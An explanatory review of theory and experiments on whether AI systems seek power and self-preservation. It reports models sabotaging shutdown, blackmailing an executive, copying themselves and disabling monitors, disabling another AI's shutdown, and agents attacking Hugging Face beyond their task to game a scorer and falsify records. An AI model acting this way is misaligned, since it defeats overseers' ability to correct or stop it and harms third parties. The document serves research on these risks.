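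The result has little to do with intelligence. The player that always picks the worst outcome avoids the ghost as often as the perfect optimiser, although surviving doesn't help it get anything it values. The player that ignores its utilities survives two times out of three because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. Unlike Bostrom's argument, the theorem doesn't require an agent to recognise any reason to survive, but it depends more on how the modeller counts outcomes.

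To predict that an agent will stay alive, an observer also has to know whether its settings apply to its actions or to their results. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player begins with five possible actions. Suppose every action except climbing down a ladder leads to death. A player that assigns rewards to the actions themselves will usually choose one of the other four and die, while one that assigns rewards to where it ends up will usually climb down.

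Turner and Tadepalli apply the same idea to training. DQN, an early method of deep reinforcement learning, explored too poorly to get out of the game's first room. No choice of rewards could have trained it to leave, so it wasn't retargetable in this respect. A method that explores further can learn to fetch a sword from another room if swords are rewarded more than keys. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach many different tasks, and that the resulting agents will tend to seek power.

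That is plausible for tasks, but an agent can be retargetable in one respect and not in another. A coffee robot could go to whichever desk it is sent to and still stop whenever someone presses its off switch. With respect to the switch, it would resemble the player that always goes to the ghost. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't apply to agents that aren't retargetable, or to agents whose aims match human interests.

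### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They assume that an agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, which is not necessarily the one its developers used. They then consider every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

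Training reveals nothing about the rewards of states that the agent never visited. Exchanging those rewards gives a different goal that fits the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom to study an agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can either shut down or continue:

1. The agent collects the reward for shutting down once. It can collect the reward for some other states again and again.
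2. Suppose the discount rate γ is 0.9 and the agent can enter a room on the next step and remain there. The room's reward then counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 times in total.
3. Suppose shutting down is worth 8 and each step in the room is worth 0.5. The agent gets 8 by shutting down and 5 by going to the room, so it shuts down.
4. If the two rewards change places, the agent gets 0.5 by shutting down and 80 by going to the room, so it stays on.

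If there are *n* such rooms, each goal that favours shutting down has *n* partners that favour staying on. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training therefore favour staying on, which is 90% for nine rooms. More rooms qualify when the agent cares more about the future. A room that it first enters on step 31 counts about 0.4 times when γ is 0.9, which is too little to qualify, but about 74 times when γ is 0.99.

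Krakovna and Kramar state their assumptions and call for work on relaxing them. They assume that no reward is negative. Suppose instead that the agent gets a reward of −1 for each step in the room and −5 for shutting down. Staying gives −10 in total, so the agent shuts down. After the exchange, staying gives −50 and shutting down gives −1, so it still shuts down. They also assume that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training. A coffee robot that could return to its usual deliveries would violate this assumption.

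The most important assumption is that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit it. CoinRun shows that training can leave more than one goal possible, but it is also evidence against this assumption. The agent usually kept running to the right in the new levels, which an agent with arbitrary rewards for those levels would not have done. Systems extend what they have learned in regular ways, so the goals that fit the training are not all equally likely.

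### Whether other values could easily have come about

Thorstad bases his main objection to the relabelling theorems on this kind of point. In his example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right. It assigns 3 to being shut down and values of 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1 and 1 to the other states, so it shuts down. If the 3 is swapped with the last 1, the agent prefers the room on the right, and if it is swapped with the first 2, the agent prefers the room on the left. Most such swaps lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

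But the agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad thinks the theorems are worrying only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values, for instance after slightly different training. He uses himself as an example, assigning 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber who thinks helping her is terrible. Different parents and a different upbringing would have changed him in many ways, but he doesn't think they could easily have given him those values.

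Adding more crimes doesn't help the argument. Suppose he could also blackmail the old lady, which he values at −150, or murder her, which he values at −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. With 99 possible crimes, the share would be 99%, but having more crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

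Krakovna and Kramar's approach partly answers this, because they exchange the values of outcomes only where training provided no evidence. If training had covered both helping and robbing old ladies, they would not exchange the values of those outcomes. Thorstad could reply that someone who has learned not to rob old ladies doesn't need a separate lesson about old men. The remaining disagreement is about how far good behaviour extends beyond the cases in training, and neither the theorems nor the comparison with human upbringing can settle that for machines.

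Thorstad also expects a superintelligent agent to learn enough about morality to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This argument is weaker because, under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent could reach that conclusion about what people value without caring about it.

Training could also make power-seeking more likely than it would be in a randomly drawn agent. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that already has a harmful long-term goal and behaves well because it expects supervisors to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour earns high reward, which reinforces the harmful goal. Once the policy detects that training is over, it seeks power more directly. This can happen only if the policy already has such a goal and understands its situation. If it does, counting relabelled values would understate the danger. Thorstad's objection therefore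 removes a reason to expect power-seeking, but it doesn't show that trained agents are less likely to seek power than random ones.

### Agents that dislike seeking power

Tarsney's theorems assume that an agent cares only about final outcomes. But as he notes at the end of his paper, an AI might also dislike the act of seeking power, just as Thorstad won't rob a bank partly because he objects to robbery itself as well as its consequences. If that dislike could be arbitrarily strong, no amount of power would be certain to attract every agent.

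Tarsney suggests a weaker tendency to seek power would probably remain. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it. These possibilities balance out, so the usefulness of power is still a reason to expect the agent to seek it. He doesn't prove this, and says a full treatment would need its own paper.

Suppose power would be worth 2 to an agent, and its feeling about seeking power is equally likely to be any number from −5 to 5. It seeks power whenever its feeling is above −2, so the probability that it does is 70%. If the feeling could be anywhere from −100 to 100, the probability falls to 51%. The tendency remains but is too weak to be much use for prediction.

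People who build an AI are not ignorant in this way, because they can try to give it an aversion. If training moves the range of feelings to between −8 and 2, the probability that the agent seeks power drops to 40%. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real systems will be random, and he allows that those systems may be predictably uninterested in power. He also points out that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, so a forecast can justify precautions even when it is too weak to predict what one system will do.

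Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility of training machines not to seek power. Developers can pursue this aim deliberately, whereas no such aim guided the evolution of animals, and he allows that it may not be very hard to achieve. The machines' aversion to seeking power would have to hold across a large enough range of inputs, including situations that the developers did not think to include in training.

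## What tests on AI systems show

Since 2024, researchers have put language models into staged situations where avoiding shutdown, protecting a goal or gaining access would help with a task. A model that resists shutdown in such a situation fits every reading of the list. The more informative experiments change one feature of the situation and check whether the behaviour changes with it:

- Researchers can remove the usefulness, for example by letting the model finish its task before they ask it to stop. Resistance that is only a means should end, while a strong drive or a learned proxy could persist.
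- They can change the final goal. A means should appear under goals it helps and disappear under goals it hinders, but a separate motive should appear under both.
- They can clarify the instructions. If a model resists because it thinks its user wants the task finished whatever happens, a clear order of priority should end the resistance.

Clear instructions are easy to add to a test, but they reveal little about motives, because a model can value staying on and still obey an order to shut down. Suppose a model values finishing its task at 6, staying on for its own sake at 1, and obeying a vague shutdown order at 4. It resists, because finishing the task and staying on are together worth 7. If a clearer order raises the value of obeying to 10, the model complies, although it values staying on as much as before.

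### Shutdown during a maths test

Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, asked models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 out of 100 runs when it had no instruction to comply, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. That fell to 7 out of 100 when Palisade told o3 to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied.

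Palisade later tested thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% when Palisade specified that the instruction to comply should "take priority over literally any other instruction".

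Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a very different result for the same phrase, with Grok 4's resistance rising from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied both the placement and the wording of the instruction, which may explain the difference. If so, models can resist almost never or almost always when given the same sentence, depending on where it is placed.

In all these runs, staying on helped the model finish the maths, so anyone who treats self-preservation as a predicted correlate of optimisation would expect some resistance. This doesn't explain as easily why models resisted more when Palisade told them that they would never run again. The message didn't affect the maths problems, so a model whose only goal was to solve them should have ignored it. The extra resistance could come from a separate motive, but the message may also have made the situation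 more like a scene in a story.

Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will. He doesn't think this supports the claim that future systems will resist when their actions are leading to a catastrophe. He points out that Palisade's single study used one task, which involved no serious harm, and that most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen models. That last point is true only of the runs in which the models were told to comply. Without that instruction, three models resisted in most runs. They were the most capable of the thirteen, which is worrying if later models will be more capable still. Palisade has also repeated the test with a robot, which resisted in some runs even after being told to allow the shutdown.

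### When the task is already finished

In 2025 Google DeepMind rebuilt Palisade's test to find out why models resist. Its paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each of five conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, shutdown before the answers are in | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message may appear and that the model must comply | 84% |
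| Clear statement that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same clear statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, shutdown after the answers are in | 100% |

The 7% covers only the runs in which Gemini immediately requested the next task, which was the step that triggered the shutdown. Google DeepMind counted all other runs as resistance, even those without sabotage, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. In the other 93% of runs, Gemini often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work, and sometimes it stopped in an attempt to comply.

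The last condition comes closest to the test that separates the readings. The researchers kept the original instructions and changed only the timing of the shutdown, so that it no longer interfered with the maths. All resistance disappeared. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs under this condition. We would expect this if the models had resisted only to finish the task, and it is strong evidence against a powerful drive to stay on.

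A weak drive is harder to exclude. A model that resisted in 0.3% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs. The models were also ordered to shut down. In the invented example above, once the task is done, staying on is worth 1 to the model and obeying even a vague order is worth 4, so it complies. A more sensitive test would give no order and let the model extend its own run when doing so would not disadvantage anyone. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation could remain, and thinks results in this environment depend too much on wording to measure one.

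The exact wording of the instructions mattered in the third condition. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even in Google DeepMind's own version of the test. Google DeepMind concluded that the main danger here is an accident in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, but the model misjudges which instruction matters most.

One reader of the post objected that ambiguity was the wrong explanation. The reader argued that the models had recognised that staying on would help them finish, as instrumental convergence predicts, and that they complied with the clearer instructions because they cared more about following them. One of the investigators answered by distinguishing two kinds of convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt its current task, while in the general kind, training has made the model inclined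 to preserve itself whenever it can. The investigator thought the experiment gave evidence only of the narrow kind.

The reader saw no need for a second kind, since a more capable model could apply the narrow reasoning to more tasks. This is a good defence of the original argument, which never required a general urge to survive, but the investigator is right that the experiment gives no reason to add one. They disagree mainly about forecasts, because narrow reasoning could become common if models pursue longer tasks with less supervision. Another reader suggested testing models whose goals come from training rather than instructions. Resistance from such a model would be harder to explain as a misunderstanding of what its user wanted.

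### Blackmail and the threat of replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" tested 16 models from several companies. Each model had an ordinary business goal and access to the emails of a fictional company. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* describes the best-known scenario, in which the model discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

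Anthropic deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to achieve their goals, so a model had to do something harmful or accept failure. The results show that some models will act harmfully under those conditions, but not how often they would do so if they could ask for more time or hand over their work.

Anthropic also tested the threat of replacement without a conflict over goals. According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, models still sometimes resorted to blackmail. This is better evidence for a separate motive than the maths test provides, but it depends on what the model expected its successor to do. Unless the model expected its successor to pursue the same goal equally well, it still had an instrumental reason to resist. Another model stopped resisting once it knew that a different model would take over its task, which suggests that such expectations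 can matter.

In Anthropic's tests, telling the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information made both behaviours less common but did not eliminate them. In Google DeepMind's maths test, clear instructions worked completely. One possible reason for the difference is that a ban on blackmail leaves the model with a goal it can't otherwise achieve, while an order to put shutdown first means the goal no longer matters. But the tests also used different tasks and models, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is correct.

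In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 a goal and let it find messages about its coming replacement. The model tried to copy itself and interfere with the new system in about 2% of tests. It tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5% of tests when the instructions strongly stressed the goal, and in fewer than 1% when they did not. This drop is roughly what one would expect if resistance is a predicted correlate of optimisation, because a model that cares less about finishing has less reason to resist. It could also mean that o1 took the strong wording as permission.

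More recent work at Google DeepMind found a similar effect. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the risk that a model would scheme to preserve itself dropped to almost nothing when the prompts didn't stress the importance of its goal. The researchers also found that businesses almost never include that kind of emphasis in their prompts.

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that training Claude on safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI had cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Newer Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. But Anthropic also found four other kinds of bad behaviour in tests of agents working alone, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* takes this as a sign that the underlying motive remains and appears in other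 ways. That could be true of the tampering, but helping with someone else's fraud doesn't obviously protect the model or its goal.

### Scenarios with opposite instructions

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, contains 76 short scenarios in six categories, including shutdown avoidance, self-replication and deception. In January 2026, *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* used it to measure how much a short addition to the prompt changes the results. One addition told the model to preserve its ability to act until it had completed its objective, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overruled. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed an instrumental strategy such as avoiding shutdown.

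For the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-30B, the rate was 81.69% with the first addition and 2.82% with the second. These figures match 58 and 2 answers out of 71. The smaller 4B version scored 4.23% with the second addition, which would be 3 out of 71, so the larger model's advantage is one answer. The study warns against reading much into differences of a few percentage points.

The fall from 58 answers to 2 shows that adding a sentence or two can make the behaviour more or less common. It is little evidence of whether the models have a motive to survive, because the first addition is practically a request for the behaviour that the judge was checking for. The study reports no results without either addition, so we can't tell what the models would do by default. The models also gave only text answers, and a model may describe a strategy it wouldn't carry out.

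### One decision seen from two sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided some of these problems by asking each model to make the same decision twice. They showed the model test scores for two AI systems, one in use and the other a possible replacement. They first told the model that it was the system in use, then that it was the proposed replacement. The replacement always scored higher on average, by up to 5 percentage points, but a model could reasonably decide that a small improvement wasn't worth switching for.

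The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old system, but recommends switching when it plays the new one. In a test of 23 models on 1,000 scenarios, the rate exceeded 40% for 13 models. It ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4, and was 61.3% for GPT-5.2.

Guessing can't explain these results. A model that chose at random each time would favour itself in both roles in 25% of scenarios and vote against itself in both roles in another 25%. Migliarini and colleagues found that models almost never did the latter. They also asked the models to judge the same scores as outsiders. These decisions usually matched the ones the models made as the proposed replacement, so most of the inconsistency came from models favouring themselves when they were the system in use.

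No assigned task depended on the model staying in use, so this behaviour looks less like a means to an end than the resistance during the maths test. Models also tended to show it less when given more time to reason. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot. If a model were working out that staying in use would help it achieve some goal, more reasoning should usually have made this clearer. The drop suggests that models have a habit of quickly siding with whatever role they are given, though longer reasoning may also have helped them notice that they were being tested.

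Tests that changed the wording support the same conclusion. Migliarini and colleagues tried several additions to the wording on two versions of Qwen3-30B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

| Addition to the prompt | Direct version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
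| The model should put the company's interests before its own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Migliarini and colleagues take the 32.1% in the last row as a sign that self-preservation competes with safety instructions. It could also mean that the direct version is worse at applying an instruction while playing a role. The study can't separate loyalty to a role from a wish to stay in use, because the model was arguing its own side in both roles. The preference was not harmless, however, since six models still had rates between 30.8% and 78.4% in a version where the old system was known to produce insecure code.

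A low rate isn't proof of good judgement either. When the researchers used real models' names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to let weaker models replace it. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to be replaced by its own successor in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, despite Claude's better scores. A model that cared about its own survival should have objected to both replacements. Gemini's choices fit the broader strategy of ensuring that similar systems exist in future, but it may just have learned to favour its developer's products.

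In 2026, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave models a chance to protect another AI system from shutdown, without telling them that their goals were important. According to Fortune, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had previously got on well with the other system. Self-preservation can't directly explain this, because the model's own survival was not at stake. The model might have learned to protect those it works with, or copied human loyalty. An evaluator who recorded only that a shutdown had failed could easily have mistaken this for a survival drive.

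### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research's chief scientist. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of those involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

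The trouble began with tasks that these agents couldn't complete in the permitted way, not with a shutdown threat meant to test their reaction. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to reach in that way. The agents could produce the right answers by other means, but they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject those answers. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain information about how the scorer worked.

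Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and concluded that the main motive was understanding the scorer rather than stealing the answers. Of these agents, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. More generally, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login details, and 44 were exploring in case something useful turned up. Most agents had several reasons, but the scorer was the primary one for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

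Access was therefore mostly a means to an end, and several agents treated it that way when its usefulness changed. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to attack, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had no reason to lose interest.

The usefulness of attacking Hugging Face also depended on a mistaken belief. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't read the agents' records, so the agents could have scored perfectly without the attack. An instrumental goal based on a false belief can therefore be as dangerous as one based on a true belief.

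This reading fits less well with the fact that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something they could share. That could be sensible under uncertainty, since access helps with many problems an agent hasn't identified yet. But training that often rewarded agents for gaining access could also have taught them to seek it without a specific purpose. The investigation did not cover how the models had been trained, so it can't rule out a learned proxy. It also can't show whether the agents valued a high score for its own sake, as Anthropic's Hacker-Opus seemed to.

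Some agents ran experiments that were likely to end their runs or ruin their scores, because the results would help other agents. Several of them thought they had already lost any chance of a good score. One still had a very large budget left and at first worried about giving up its chance, but it went ahead after deciding that its prospects were probably close to zero anyway. Another agent cancelled a risky experiment because it estimated at least a 10% risk to its own score and less than a 5% chance that the experiment would help.

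A strong drive to survive would have made the first agent's choice unlikely. Both choices are consistent with agents protecting their runs as long as this served some other purpose. That purpose wasn't always their own score, because many agents helped others to their own detriment. A researcher told the investigators that the models had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped.

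The agents' instructions clearly limited them to one method, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so ambiguous instructions are a poor explanation for the attack. Very few held back because it was out of scope. One agent noted that it was, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

### Whether to believe the agents' reasoning

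The conclusions about motives rest largely on what the agents wrote while reasoning. A model's written reasoning can leave out what affected its choice, or make the choice look more deliberate than it was. These agents also had a strong incentive to mislead the scorer. About 7% of the records contained disguised actions, though the investigators found only small and obvious tests.

There are some reasons to take the agents' written reasoning seriously. The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in changing their written thoughts, and at least one suspected that nobody was recording those thoughts. They also openly described plans to cheat, which they would not have written to impress an audience. Their actions usually matched their reasoning, as when the coordinator lost interest after the search for a connection failed.

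The counts are less certain than the examples. The investigators had about 1,300 records, many of them extremely long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They didn't have time to check its labels for the 100 agents carefully. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that its account was misleading. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, so it may have made the agents' reasons sound better than they were. The figure of 97 could easily be wrong, but only a large error would overturn the finding that most agents were trying to get information about the scorer.

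### Imitation of human writing

Language models learn from human writing, including many stories about people and machines that fight to survive. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that the self-preservation seen in experiments most likely reflects a pattern in this text rather than the models' own reasoning. For example, a model that blackmails an executive might be reproducing a plot common in those stories.

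Several results fit this explanation. The models Palisade tested resisted more when told they would never run again, which makes the situation more dramatic but doesn't change the instrumental case for resisting. Qwen3 models defended their position less when the replacement was a version of themselves. Anthropic reduced blackmail partly by training Claude on stories in which AI behaves well, although that training also included explicit principles.

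On InstrumentalEval, the base version of Qwen3-30B, which has had no training to follow instructions, proposed instrumental strategies in 60% of its usable answers when the prompt encouraged them and in about 25% when the prompt discouraged them. It probably learned these strategies from its training text. But human writing contains good advice about how to get things done as well as stories about survival, so the model could have learned instrumental reasoning from that text too.

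Imitation explains the maths test less well. When Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply after a warning, its written thoughts were about finishing the task or not losing its work, and being told it would be wiped had no effect once the instructions were clear. The Hugging Face agents also don't fit a simple version of the imitation theory well. They used dramatic words such as "permadeath" and "sacrifice", but some chose to sacrifice themselves. Human stories contain both noble deaths and desperate escapes, so imitation could explain either choice. To make a prediction, defenders of the theory must specify in advance which kind of story a model will follow.

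A good test would describe shutdown as routine maintenance in some runs and as death in others, and keep everything else the same, including how useful it is for the system to stay on. Imitation would be the better explanation if resistance depended mainly on the description, and instrumental reasoning would be the better explanation if it depended mainly on whether the task was finished.

Imitation explains where a behaviour comes from, but not necessarily what role it now has in the model. A copied pattern could be a shallow habit that disappears when the prompt is reworded, or training could reinforce it until it works like a strong drive. *Existential Indifference* points out that if self-preservation is a learned pattern, developers can try to change it with ordinary fine-tuning. Anthropic's results with Claude are encouraging, at least for the scenario it tested.

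### Awareness of being tested

A model may resist more or less often if it treats the situation as a possible test rather than as real. In the maths test, Gemini's reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle and that the real challenge was to finish anyway. Google DeepMind found such reasoning in 33% of the runs in which the model failed to comply under the original instructions, and in 89% of the failures that remained after a warning to comply.

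This is a fall from about 307 runs to about 142. The warning greatly reduced the other failures but was less effective when the model suspected a puzzle, which suggests that suspicion helped cause the resistance. To be more confident, we would need to know how often the model had the same suspicion in runs where it complied.

In the blackmail test, by contrast, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real. If models behave better when they suspect a test, results from obvious tests will underestimate the danger. But a model already inclined to blackmail someone may be more likely to treat the situation as real, so the statement needn't be the cause.

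Migliarini and colleagues tested the effect of telling the two versions of Qwen3-30B that they were in an evaluation. The rate for the direct version barely changed, from 76.6% to 78.7%. The rate for the reasoning version fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, but its original rate had a standard deviation of 14.9 points across repeated runs, so the fall could be partly or wholly due to chance. Researchers cannot apply a single correction to test results to predict behaviour in ordinary use.

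The Hugging Face agents correctly identified their task as an evaluation, and much of what they did was an attempt to pass it, but the systems they attacked were real. An incident can therefore be harmful even when the agents are aware of being tested, and in this case their attempt to do well in the test led to the harm.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and judged the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". They use this phrase to describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not to estimate a probability. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property and was likely to apply outside the experiment. None of the studies did well on the last point.

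The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it does not include the systems in the newest tests. Uuk and colleagues note that they chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. Even so, they found the evidence weak. They don't take this to refute the theoretical arguments for instrumental convergence, which may apply mainly to more capable systems. They add that realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviour may never be possible, since no responsible researcher would let a model seize real resources.

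The Hugging Face incident partly fills this gap, because the target was real and nobody had designed the situation to provoke an attack. But nobody ran the same agents for comparison on tasks they could complete, or with a scorer that they knew wouldn't read their records. Google DeepMind's maths test includes the comparisons, but its setting is artificial. In both cases, models adopted instrumental behaviour when it seemed to help with a task, and at least some dropped it when it no longer did.

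| Study | Reading it favours | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade's shutdown tests | Predicted correlate, with some sign of a separate motive when models would never run again | Ambiguous instructions, or imitation of stories about survival |
| Google DeepMind's version of the maths test | Predicted correlate | A survival motive weaker than the model's tendency to obey |
| Anthropic's blackmail tests | Predicted correlate when the goal was at stake, possibly a strong drive or learned proxy when only replacement threatened | Doubt about the successor, imitation, or a lack of harmless options |
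| Apollo's tests of o1 | Predicted correlate, since resistance fell when the instructions stressed the goal less | The model may have taken strong wording as permission |
| *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, using InstrumentalEval | None in particular | The models may have written what the prompt asked for |
| Migliarini and colleagues | Learned habit or proxy, since no assigned task depended on staying in use | Loyalty to an assigned role, or awareness of the test |
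| The Berkeley and Santa Cruz tests on protecting other systems | None of the readings of self-preservation | Learned cooperation, or imitation of human loyalty |
| Wijk and colleagues on the Hugging Face attack | Predicted correlate, with access as a means to a better score | A learned proxy for access or for high scores, or errors in the AI-assisted analysis |
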